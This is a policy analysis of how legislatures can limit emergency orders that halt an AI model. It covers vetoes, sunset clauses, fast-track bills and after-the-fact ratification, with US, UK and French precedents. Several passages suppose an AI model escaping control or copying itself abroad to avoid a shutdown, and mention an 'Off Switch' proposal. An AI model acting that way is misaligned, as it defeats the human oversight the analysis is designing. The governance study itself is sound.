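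In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated had no substitute. Even with a perfect trigger, a government could fail if it had no engineers on call or no contact at a cloud company. The paper recommends choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis now, which would cost little. It doesn't specify when that agency should act, so a legislature would still have to write the trigger.

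Barnett and Scher (2025) make a more ambitious case for preparation in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction on its present course. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development worldwide, before there is agreement to use it. They say it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity ought to have this ability, but it will probably be controversial, because people who fear an unjustified halt have good reason to worry about making one easier. That concern is a reason to settle the limits on the switch while building it.

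Gruetzemacher's proposals for resilience should attract less opposition. He recommends protecting food, medicine and power supplies against the side effects of emergency shutdowns, partly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that people can live through it. This lowers C in the formula. A hospital that has practiced working without its AI model loses less if an official halts the model by mistake or if the model breaks down.

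## Can a legislature end an emergency measure it dislikes?

In the United States, Congress usually can't end an emergency order that the president wants to continue, even after the danger has passed. Ending an emergency takes a new law, which the president can veto. Congress did not intend this when it granted the power. An order to halt an AI model could therefore outlast the danger, and a hospital that relies on the model can plan for a few weeks without it but not for an indefinite halt.

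### How Congress lost its own vote

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying an emergency still in force that President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee found three more still in force, including one that President Nixon had declared over a postal strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which still lets a president declare an emergency alone. A declaration lets the president use powers in other statutes, such as the economic powers used for sanctions. But the act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each chamber and doesn't go to the president.

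The chambers were also supposed to meet every six months to consider such a vote. Representative Romano Mazzoli described this to the House as "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies. But one Senate committee reviewed one emergency twice in 1980, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another review until 2005.

Congress lost the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the United States because deporting him would cause extreme hardship. The House canceled their decision by its own vote, as immigration law allowed. The Supreme Court held that this legislative veto was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that a vote that changes somebody's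 legal rights is lawmaking, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that nearly 200 statutory provisions contained a legislative veto. He thought Congress would now have to choose between refusing to delegate power and giving up control of it.

In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference because a disagreement between Congress and the president would end in an impasse either way. That was true only because the Supreme Court had already taken away the concurrent resolution's legal force. Under the 1976 text, majorities in both chambers could have ended an emergency even if the president objected.

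When Congress passed the act in 1976, it consented to give presidents a power that it could take back by majority vote. Since 1983, presidents have held that power without the condition, and it is not clear that any Congress would have granted it on those terms.

### 146 representatives or 34 senators

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators at full attendance. The president therefore needs only 146 representatives or 34 senators to keep an emergency in force. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress approved them, the president would need a majority in both chambers.

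The Congress elected in November 2026 shows how much the rule matters. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races are still open. Minnesota is recounting one, and Louisiana will hold runoffs for the other two on December 12, as Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reports. Suppose that President Trump's administration halted an AI model under an emergency law, and that every Democrat opposed the halt while every Republican supported it:

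| | Continue unless stopped | Lapse unless approved |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to end the measure | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | Enough to defeat approval in either chamber |
| Republicans the Democrats would need | 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate | None |
| Votes needed to keep the measure | 146 in the House or 34 in the Senate | 218 in the House and 50 in the Senate, plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote |
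| Democrats the Republicans would need | None | 45 in the House and 6 in the Senate |

Even if Democrats win all three remaining races, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. The largest Democratic House majority in decades could therefore pass a resolution against the halt and still have it blocked by a veto. If the halt instead needed legislative approval to continue, the same majority could end it by declining to approve it.

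Kill Switch orders would continue unless stopped. A FRONTIER order would in effect do the same if the commerce secretary kept renewing it, because Congress would need to pass a new law to end it.

### The border wall and the tariffs

In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to get money for a wall. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) recounts that Congress had repeatedly refused to give him the funds. A legislature can hardly refuse consent more clearly, and Congress then moved quickly to end the emergency. A House member introduced a resolution to do so on February 22. The House passed it by 245 to 182 four days later, and the Senate passed it by 59 to 41 on March 14. Trump vetoed it the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

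Congress tried again that September. The Senate voted 54 to 41 to end the emergency and the House agreed by 236 to 174, but Trump vetoed that resolution too. The Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him. President Biden ended the emergency when he took office in 2021, and Trump reinstated it when he returned in 2025.

The tariff emergencies led to a similar fight. On February 1, 2025, Trump declared an emergency over drugs entering from Canada and used it to tax Canadian imports. The Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency that April. In October it passed resolutions against the tariffs on Brazil (52 to 48), Canada (50 to 46), and most other countries (51 to 47). For most of that time, the House did not vote. The act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution, after which the full chamber can take it up. In March 2025, House Republicans adopted a rule that the remaining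 days of the session would not count as calendar days toward that deadline, so the 15 days could not run out.

Speaker Mike Johnson's attempt to keep blocking votes failed in February 2026, and the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency. AP (2026) called the vote "largely symbolic" because Trump was almost certain to veto the measure. With 430 members voting, an override would have needed 287 votes. Trump also threatened the six Republicans who had voted against him (The Blaze, *Trump threatens Republican lawmakers after 6 defy him in House vote*, 2026).

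Nine days later, the Supreme Court ruled that the economic powers act does not authorize tariffs. Trump then ended the emergency tariffs, which Congress had been unable to do, but in March he renewed the emergency behind the broadest of them for another year.

If emergencies lapsed unless Congress approved them, the border emergency would probably have ended in the spring of 2019 and the Canada emergency in the spring of 2025, assuming members had voted the same way. But they might have voted differently. A Republican senator risks little by voting against the president when everyone knows the vote will change nothing, but would face far more pressure from the White House if the vote would end the tariffs. The recorded votes are better evidence of what members thought than of how they would have voted under that rule.

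### Fifty-one emergencies

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies under the act. Only one had become law, the 2023 resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which President Biden signed. Congress had never ended an emergency over a president's veto.

An emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues, as *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. The official who benefits from the power therefore decides whether to keep it. The Congressional Record carried four of these renewals on November 5, 2026, when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026).

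According to the status notes in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, 51 emergencies were in force on June 24, 2026. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The median emergency dated from September 2018, almost eight years earlier.

These figures look worse than they are, because most of the emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments, armed groups or drug traffickers that few members of Congress want to lift. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five of the emergencies, concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and none got more than 30 votes.

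Still, the list shows that when the executive can renew its own powers every year, emergencies become an ordinary tool of policy, and controversial ones continue on the same terms as uncontroversial ones. FRONTIER requires written findings, not just a notice, but a secretary who believed in an order would seldom have trouble writing new ones.

### A 60-day clock that presidents stop

On paper, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets the opposite default for war. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to leave safely, unless Congress has authorized the operation.

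The resolution's weak point is that it does not define "hostilities". In 2011 President Obama joined a bombing campaign in Libya. When the 60 days ran out, his lawyers argued that the campaign did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of return fire. In June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the campaign, which continued until October. The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025, 60 days after telling Congress about its attacks on boats it accused of carrying drugs.

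The same ambiguity helped stop a vote in January 2026. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further military action there. Six days later, Republican leaders argued that no hostilities were under way, so the resolution no longer qualified for a quick vote. The Senate agreed 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

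Courts have not enforced the deadline either. When members of Congress sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because the members lacked standing, the legal right to sue.

An AI law could avoid both problems. Its time limit could start when the secretary serves a written order on a company, an event officials could hardly deny. The company would also have standing to sue, because the order would be costing it money. If the government tried to enforce a 30-day order on day 31, a judge could rule for the company without deciding what counts as an emergency.

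### Rules that make the government come back

Other laws and proposals use much shorter clocks:

| Rule | Lapses after | Who must approve | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | 7 days from when ministers present the regulations to Parliament | Both Houses | Never |
| French state of emergency (1955 law) | 12 days | Parliament, by passing a law | 2015–2017, among others |
| ARTICLE ONE Act, a US bill of 2019 | 30 days | Both chambers, with the president's signature | Never enacted |
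| US War Powers Resolution | 60 days, or 90 for a safe withdrawal | Both chambers, with the president's signature | Presidents dispute when it applies |

If Parliament is away when ministers make emergency regulations, the British act requires it to return within about five days, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether Parliament is in recess. But ministers whose regulations lapse may make new ones, and nothing in the act forbids them from making the same regulations again. Doing so would hurt the government politically, but a court might not stop it.

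Approval also means less in Britain than it would in the United States, because the prime minister normally controls the House of Commons. A refusal would more likely come from the House of Lords, where governments often lack a majority. It would be awkward for an unelected chamber to end an emergency measure that the elected one had approved.

Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act during the fight over the border wall. The bill would have required Congress to approve an emergency within 30 days and again every year. It exempted emergencies based only on the economic powers act, so it would have left most sanctions alone. In November 2026, Somin urged Congress to use its present opportunity to start limiting these powers (*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*). His recommendations include short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer judicial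 review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

The president can veto such a reform too, so changing the default is as hard as ending an emergency. Congress could get around this by putting the reform into a bill the president needs. Wiblin suggests using the annual defense bill to fund AI oversight, since a veto would leave the military without a budget. It would be easier to write the right default into a new AI law from the start, while the executive still wants something from Congress.

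### When do approval votes become routine?

France's use of its rule shows how approval works over time. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. It let officials confine people to their homes and search buildings without a judge's warrant. Within a week, the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend it for three months. Parliament extended it five more times, and it ended on November 1, 2017, after almost two years.

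In May 2016 the Assembly approved a third extension by 46 votes to 20. So few of its 577 members voted that it's hard to call this serious consent. But the government had stopped asking for the power to search buildings, perhaps because having to return to parliament made it reconsider what it needed. On July 14 Hollande said he would let the emergency end that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The Assembly then restored the search powers and extended the emergency for six months by 489 votes to 26.

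Every extension passed, and by the time the emergency ended, a new antiterrorism law had made versions of some of the emergency powers permanent. Israel has been under a declared emergency since 1948. Since the 1990s, the law has required parliament to renew it at least yearly, and parliament has always done so.

The need for approval can restrain a government even if the legislature never votes no, because a government that expects to lose may drop its request before the vote. Canada's government, for example, revoked its 2022 emergency while the Senate was still debating whether to confirm it. Hollande's plan to let the French emergency end, had it gone ahead, would not have appeared in the voting record either.

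The American votes of 2019 and 2025 suggest that legislative approval is a real check when different parties control the legislature and the executive, or when a measure hurts the voters of the president's own party. It is probably a formality when one party controls both and the public is frightened. Approval of an AI halt could be either. Members might vote for a halt almost unanimously the week after an attack on hospitals, but later hear from businesses that cannot work without the model. Members from both parties would have such businesses in their districts, so opposition to a long halt might be less partisan than opposition to most emergency measures.

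### What comparisons between countries show

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index that compares who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and what extra powers the executive gains, such as suspending rights or censoring the press. In *Emergencies* (2022), they combined the index with data on natural disasters in many countries to test whether fewer people died where governments had stronger emergency powers, after accounting for each disaster's severity.

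They found the reverse. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency had more deaths, and basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power. The finding about rights is more relevant here because a required approval vote makes an emergency harder to declare.

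The study can't show that the rules caused these results. Countries with weak institutions may both write generous emergency clauses and handle earthquakes badly, and statistical controls only partly correct for this. The index covers constitutions rather than ordinary statutes, so it would miss both the National Emergencies Act and any AI law. The study also doesn't isolate what happens when a measure lapses because the legislature has not approved it. Earthquakes also differ from AI emergencies, in which a system could copy itself to another country while parliament debates. Still, the study casts doubt on the common assumption that giving an executive more power in an emergency will save more lives.

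### A clause for an AI law, and the risk of deadlock

An AI law that put Congress in control might say:

> An order under this section ends 30 days after the secretary serves it, unless Congress has approved that order by joint resolution. No approval lasts longer than 90 days. The secretary may not issue another order concerning the same model on substantially the same facts. Anyone bound by the order may sue to enforce its expiration.

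This would not revive the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*, because the order would end on a date set by a law that a president had signed, not by one chamber's vote. The president would have to sign an approval, but would normally want to, since the order came from his own administration. The right to sue matters because a deadline can pass without consequences. The Brennan Center notes that one of the emergencies concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president published the renewal notice late. He then renewed it as though it had never lapsed.

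Congress would also have to guarantee itself a vote. Unless the law limited debate, a minority of 41 senators could still block approval by filibuster, the Senate practice of delaying a vote without limit. The timetable in the National Emergencies Act is too slow for a 30-day order because it allows each chamber 15 days in committee and three more on the floor, or 36 days in all. An AI law could allow each chamber five days in committee and two on the floor, so that both finished within 14 days.

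The main objection to the clause is that it could release a dangerous system by accident. Congress might fail to vote because of a government shutdown, a fight over an unrelated amendment or an attack that kept members from meeting. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a timetable in the statute would not fully prevent this. A House majority can now keep an emergency in force by blocking a vote. If orders lapsed unless approved, blocking a vote would end the order instead, and a model that had tried to escape might be back online the next day.

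The size of this risk can be estimated from the earlier example of a 30-day suspension, which loses $2 billion if it is a mistake and saves $50 billion if it is not. Suppose Congress is deadlocked on day 30 and the danger still has a 20 percent chance of being real. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of $10 billion, while each further 30 days of suspension has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, so suspension would remain the better choice for about six months. If the chance has fallen to 2 percent, the expected cost is $1 billion for releasing the model and nearly $2 billion for another 30 days of suspension, so letting the order lapse is better.

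So neither default is right in every deadlock, and somebody has to judge how strong the evidence still is. The secretary is a poor choice, because the lapse exists to check him or her. Congress could instead let a federal judge extend an order once, by 14 days, if Commerce proved that the danger continued. It would be safer to allow this whether a chamber had voted no or had failed to vote. If the judge could grant an extension only when a chamber had failed to vote, a single chamber's no vote would have a legal effect of its own, which the Supreme Court forbade in *Chadha*. No order could last more than 44 days without Congress's approval, so a minority in Congress could not keep it in force any longer.

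## Can a legislature pass a law fast enough instead?

Sometimes it can. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in one day in 1933, and Britain's Parliament has occasionally acted as quickly. If legislatures could always do this, they would have much less reason to give an official emergency powers over AI in advance. Members could wait for the emergency, find out what had happened and vote on the exact measure it required. Their speed depends partly on procedure, but more on whether members already agree.

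### How fast-track procedures work

A British bill goes through several stages in the House of Commons and then in the House of Lords. The usual minimum gaps between stages listed by the Institute for Government add up to roughly ten weeks for a long bill. A fast-tracked bill goes through the same stages with shorter gaps. In the Commons, the government only has to win a vote on the timetable, which it normally can because it has a majority. According to the House of Lords Library's *Fast tracking legislation*, a rule dating from 1715 prevents the Lords from taking two stages of a bill on the same day unless members agree to suspend it. In December 2020, a bill to carry out the government's trade agreement with the European Union became law the day after it was published. If Parliament is in recess, ministers can ask for its recall.

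The US Congress has shortcuts too, but they usually need more than a simple majority. The House of Representatives can suspend its rules and pass a bill after 40 minutes of debate, with no amendments from the floor, if two-thirds of the members voting agree. House leaders can also bring up a bill under a special rule, which takes only a majority. The Senate moves fastest by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. If one does, supporters need 60 votes to end debate, and the waiting periods can take about a week even with those votes. From January, the Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60. The president has ten days after receiving the bill, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

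The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban shows how the House and Senate differ in speed. The House passed the bill under suspension of the rules eight days after its introduction, by 352 votes to 65. The Senate did not vote until congressional leaders put a revised version into a foreign aid package, which became law 50 days after the original bill was introduced.

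Congress can also set a timetable in advance. Under past trade laws, it committed to voting on certain trade agreements by a deadline, with limited debate, no amendments and no filibuster. An AI law could set the same rules for a bill to halt a model, although members would give up the right to amend a text they had not yet seen.

The European Union is slower because passing a law involves three institutions. The European Commission normally has to propose the law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments both have to approve it. Under its urgent procedure, Parliament can vote to skip the usual committee report, but this doesn't speed up agreement among the governments.

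A British government that can count on the Commons for a quick vote is unlikely to be refused there, and a vote it is certain to win adds little to a minister's order. Eric Metcalfe of the legal charity JUSTICE told the inquiry behind the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) that he knew of no case in 20 or 30 years in which Parliament had turned down a request to fast-track a bill.

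### What happened to laws passed in a hurry

| Law | Time to pass | Reason for the hurry | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Emergency Banking Act 1933 | 1 day | Run on the banks | The 1933 banking emergency was still in force in the 1970s |
| UK Criminal Justice (Terrorism and Conspiracy) Act 1998 | 2 days | Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland | Prosecutors had apparently never used its main provision by 2009 |
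| UK Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 | 3 days | Failure of the bank Northern Rock | Parliament passed a permanent law in 2009 |
| UK Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 | 17 days | Court ruling against detention without trial | Parliament repealed it in 2011 |
| UK Criminal Evidence (Witness Anonymity) Act 2008 | Under 3 weeks | Court ruling on anonymous witnesses | Parliament passed a permanent law in 2009 |
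| UK Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 | 1 month | September 11 attacks | Britain's highest court ruled against its power to detain foreign suspects without trial |
| US TikTok law 2024 | 50 days | Fear of Chinese control | The Supreme Court upheld it, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it |

There is little evidence that hurried laws are badly drafted, though critics often claim they are. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the Lords committee that rushed legislation was "invariably bad". When members asked for examples of fast-tracked laws that had proved redundant or unworkable, its representative could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. The Commons passed that act in one sitting after a series of dog attacks, and owners then disputed in court what counted as a pit bull. But the Lords had considered the same bill at the normal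 pace, so haste can't fully explain its problems.

The committee counted more than 30 fast-tracked bills in 20 years, and one law professor estimated that they made up less than 5 percent of the total. Nobody compared them systematically with ordinary bills. Witnesses tended to discuss the laws they disliked, so their examples cannot show how often haste causes bad drafting.

There is better evidence that hurried laws can outlast their purpose. In November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The act would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it, and Parliament did so year after year. In 2000, Parliament put many of its provisions into a permanent law. Lord Baker, a former home secretary, defended the renewals because they gave Parliament a regular debate on terrorism. The law professor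 Brice Dickson replied that the debates were short and that members received little evidence of how the act was working. He added that the official reviewers never asked whether ordinary law would be enough.

A sunset clause can also create a second emergency. In 2005 the government rushed through new terrorism powers partly because its 2001 law had set a deadline, and the two Houses sat for 36 hours to settle their differences. The two temporary laws of 2008 worked out better in this respect, because Parliament had permanent replacements ready within about a year and a half. A legislature that passes an AI law with an end date should therefore start work on the replacement well before then.

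Haste also helps ministers pass measures that are not urgent. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the committee that the temptation to add such measures to an emergency bill was "nearly irresistible". When Parliament was recalled after the Omagh bombing in 1998, Prime Minister Tony Blair told it that he was using the recall to enact "long-held plans" on conspiracies to commit crimes abroad. If Congress had rushed through FRONTIER in July, members who wanted the power to suspend a dangerous model would also have had to accept the bill's limits on state AI laws.

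### The Lords committee's tests

The Lords committee did not try to list the emergencies that justify a fast-tracked bill. It proposed five principles for judging one:

- Parliament can still scrutinize the bill effectively.
- The law is technically sound.
- The people and organizations it affects have a chance to influence it.
- It is a proportionate and justified response that does not endanger constitutional rights.
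- The government and Parliament make it openly.

The committee wanted a minister to justify the hurry in a statement to the Lords and in the notes published with the bill. It also wanted relevant committees and outside groups to be able to comment before the main debate where possible. It said fast-tracked laws should normally have a sunset clause, and Parliament should normally review how they have worked.

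UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010) reports that the government accepted the duty to explain itself but would only consider sunset clauses case by case. The explanation is useful because it gives members a claim to test, but a minister can comply by giving a weak reason, and the government can still win the vote. The House of Lords Library notes that in 2019 the committee was still complaining about routine fast-tracking of bills for Northern Ireland, which it called "unacceptable" and "unsustainable".

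The Kill Switch Act would have done badly on these tests if Congress had passed it the day after its introduction. Hospitals and other customers would have had no time to comment, and the bill has no sunset clause. Its sponsors would also have struggled to explain why it had to pass that week, since the attack on Hugging Face had ended ten days earlier. The risk that another attack might come at any time is a reason to legislate soon, but it does not justify skipping hearings altogether.

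### The AI bills were ready in July

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, so Lieu had a draft before the attack became public. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the Act was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The incident may have affected when the sponsors acted and how much attention they got, but it cannot have been the reason they wrote the bill.

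FRONTIER also began before the incident. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and asked for comments, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety groups objected to its limits on state law, while the industry group NetChoice thought its audits were too aggressive. Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill that cut the draft's deadline for reporting a safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours and limited the override of state law to three subjects.

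This was a sensible way to prepare a bill, with one important exception. The power to suspend a model, the part of FRONTIER that Congress would most need in an emergency, was added in July. The public comments on the June draft could not have covered it, so it had received less public discussion than the rest of the bill.

Congress had the text of both bills on July 23, but both were still in committee in early December. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass his bill before the session ended, Broadband Breakfast reports. The House had sent FRONTIER to the Science, Space and Technology Committee as well as Energy and Commerce. Trahan's rewrite would change FRONTIER's limits on state law and add rules for AI systems that help build new models, but Obernolte had not agreed to it, according to Lau and colleagues.

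So a lack of legislative text did not cause the delay. The dispute over state law explains part of FRONTIER's trouble. A separate bill on emergency powers would avoid that dispute, but the Kill Switch Act is such a bill, and it has not advanced either. Members have less reason to prioritize such a bill when no attack is under way. During an attack, they might pass it in days, but they would have to settle all the questions they had left open under pressure.

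### Keeping a bill ready

One middle course is to debate a bill in advance and pass it only if an emergency comes. Drafting in advance is common, but governments often do it in private. The Home Office later admitted that it had drawn up plans for the 1974 terrorism law in 1973. Clive Walker, a professor of criminal justice, told the Lords committee that he objected to the government preparing in secret and revealing the plans only when Parliament was least able to resist, but not to the preparation itself.

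Britain tried a more open version in 2011. The government published draft bills that would let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days before charging them, instead of 14, and planned to introduce one only if it became necessary. A committee of both Houses doubted that the plan would work. Parliament might be in recess when the police needed the extra time. Ministers also could not fully explain the case for the bill without prejudicing the suspects' trials, so members would vote with very little information. The committee preferred to let a minister extend the limit by order. The government kept its plan for emergency bills but agreed that a minister should have this power when Parliament was dissolved for an election.

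Congress could prepare an AI bill in the same open way. A committee could publish a text with blanks for the model, the companies and the length of the halt. It could hear from hospitals, cloud companies and developers, and settle the rules on evidence and compensation. In an emergency, members would fill in the blanks and vote. They would have to revisit the text regularly, since FRONTIER needed an addition within four months.

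Filling in a company's name could conflict with the US Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. TikTok made this objection to the 2024 law, but the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it because the law was meant to protect national security and was not a punishment. A short halt based on evidence of danger would probably survive too, though a permanent ban passed in anger at one company would be more vulnerable.

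One advantage of a fresh vote over a delegated power is that members would know which model they were stopping and roughly who would lose service. They could also approve a measure that no existing law covers, such as disconnecting rented computers from an escaped model. If a secretary refused to use a delegated power, Congress could order the halt itself, although the president could veto the bill.

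But members may know less than they think. In late July, OpenAI had the transcripts that later showed its first explanation of the attack was mistaken. In a case involving classified intelligence, most members might see only a summary from the officials who wanted the bill. Steven Durno of the Law Society warned the Lords committee that ministers could hurry legislators into passing security laws based on arguments the legislators had no way to test.

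Politicians also gain from being seen to act. Chilcot told the committee that Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the 1974 terrorism law, said the best headline he ever had was "Jenkins acts", which did not mention what he had done. A bill that Congress had already debated would reduce this problem because members would have considered its costs calmly, though they might still fill in its blanks too broadly.

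Even the fastest vote would be too slow for a model that could copy itself within hours. A short order issued under delegated authority could cover the time before a vote, and Congress could then pass the prepared bill as the approval it would have to give within 30 days. Congress could delegate the measures it was willing to permit without knowing the specific threat, such as suspending a model, and keep the most harmful ones, such as cutting off a region's electricity, for a vote when members could see what they would be stopping.

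## Is approval after the fact real approval?

Ratification approves something an official has already done, perhaps without any legal power to do it, whereas a vote to extend an emergency order mainly decides what happens next. An official who ordered an American cloud company to disconnect an escaped model today would probably lack the legal power to do so, because no statute clearly allows the order, but Congress could still approve it afterwards.

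### What private law requires

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in business. Suppose an employee agrees to buy a warehouse for her company without permission. If the company later approves the purchase, the law treats it as authorized from the start. Lawyers call the company the principal and the employee its agent.

In *Ratification*, DeMott explains that a principal must know all the material facts and make clear which act it is adopting. She describes a lawyer who settled a claim for $25,000 without permission from his client, who had been injured in a crash, and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had approved the settlement by keeping this money, but a Colorado court would not assume that without looking further into the facts.

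*Wille v. Lutnick* (Richardson, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, lists further conditions. The principal must have the power to authorize the act both when the agent does it and when the principal approves it. Approval comes too late if the other party has withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding that party to the deal would be unfair. The Supreme Court applied a similar rule to the government in 1994. The Federal Election Commission had filed an appeal that it had no power to file alone, and the Solicitor General approved it more than 120 days after the deadline. By then he could not have filed it himself, so his approval had no effect.

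These rules turn the four questions about consent into conditions for ratification by a public body:

- It could have authorized the act itself.
- It votes on that specific act.
- It knows the material facts, including those that embarrass the official.
- It can still refuse without causing a disaster, and its refusal would change something.

The last condition is stricter than private law, though private law does recognize the problem. DeMott gives the example of an agent who lends the principal's money without permission to a borrower who then goes bankrupt. Filing a claim in the bankruptcy does not excuse the agent, because the principal is only trying to limit the loss. A legislature can be in the same position when an official has done something the legislature cannot undo.

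The law also has to decide whether silence counts as approval. In Germany, the other party to an unauthorized contract can ask the principal to approve it, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. An early draft of the Principles of European Contract Law treated silence as approval. The German rule suits emergency powers better, because if silence counted as approval, an official would gain from anything that delayed a vote.

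American courts have been lenient with the government about after-the-fact approval. In *Wille*, people who made their living swimming with Hawaii's spinner dolphins challenged a federal rule that bars people from coming within 50 yards of the animals. They argued that the deputy who signed the rule lacked the constitutional authority to issue it. After they sued, the head of the agency declared that he had independently reviewed the rule and adopted it. Judge Richardson held that this cured any defect in the deputy's signature.

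A commerce secretary could probably ratify an AI order in the same way if a deputy had signed it without authority. But if the secretary also lacked that authority, only Congress could supply it. The government also had not punished anyone in the dolphin case for breaking the rule. If Congress ratified an unauthorized shutdown order, the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws should still protect an executive who had ignored the order before the vote.

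### What Congress approved in 1861

The best-known American ratification came at the start of the Civil War. Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter, a federal fort in South Carolina, on April 12, 1861, when Congress was not in session. Three days later President Lincoln called out 75,000 militia and summoned Congress to meet on July 4, 80 days away.

In the meantime, Lincoln blockaded Southern ports and let his commanding general suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge decide whether a detention is lawful. On May 3 he called for about 42,000 volunteers to serve for three years and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies.

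In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln defended the militia call and the blockade as legal. He said he had ordered the larger forces "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify them, and added that he had done nothing beyond Congress's own powers. This last claim is close to the private-law rule that a principal can ratify only what it could have authorized.

Lincoln denied that he had broken any law by suspending habeas corpus, though he asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted to avoid violating that one. The Constitution permits suspension in a rebellion but does not specify who may order it, and Lincoln argued that the danger could not wait for Congress to assemble. Chief Justice Roger Taney had already ruled in May that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. Lincoln left it to Congress to decide whether to legislate.

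On August 6, in an act that raised soldiers' pay, Congress approved all the president's orders since March 4 concerning the army, the navy, the militia and the volunteers, making them as valid as if it had authorized them in advance. In a later case summarized by Justia, the Supreme Court held that the act had ratified a May promise of a $100 bounty to new recruits, so the government owed a private the bounty.

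The act did not mention habeas corpus. Senators had debated a separate resolution to approve its suspension but never voted on it. So Congress did not approve everything Lincoln had done, which makes its approval of the larger army more believable. Even so, members could hardly have refused the army, because the Union had lost the Battle of Bull Run two weeks earlier and sending the volunteers home might have lost the war.

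The detentions continued while Congress withheld approval of the suspension of habeas corpus. Congress did not legislate until March 1863, almost two years after the first suspension. The Habeas Corpus Act authorized the president to suspend the right during the rebellion and let officials who were sued or prosecuted cite his orders as a defense. In return, it let some prisoners seek release if a grand jury finished its session without indicting them. Congress got good terms considering how late it acted, but they did little for people who had already spent months in military prisons.

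Members of Congress in 1861 also lacked some of the facts. That April, Lincoln had told the Treasury to advance $2 million to three private citizens in New York for military supplies, without security or an appropriation. He did not explain this to Congress until May 1862.

In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the owners of four ships captured under the blockade argued before the Supreme Court that the navy had no right to seize the ships before Congress recognized the war in July 1861. The Court ruled against most of their claims by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that the president had to meet the war as he found it, without waiting for Congress. He added that if Lincoln had needed Congress's approval, the August act had cured the defect. Because the Court had already upheld the blockade on the first ground, the case is weaker authority for ratification than it would be if the decision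 had depended on the act.

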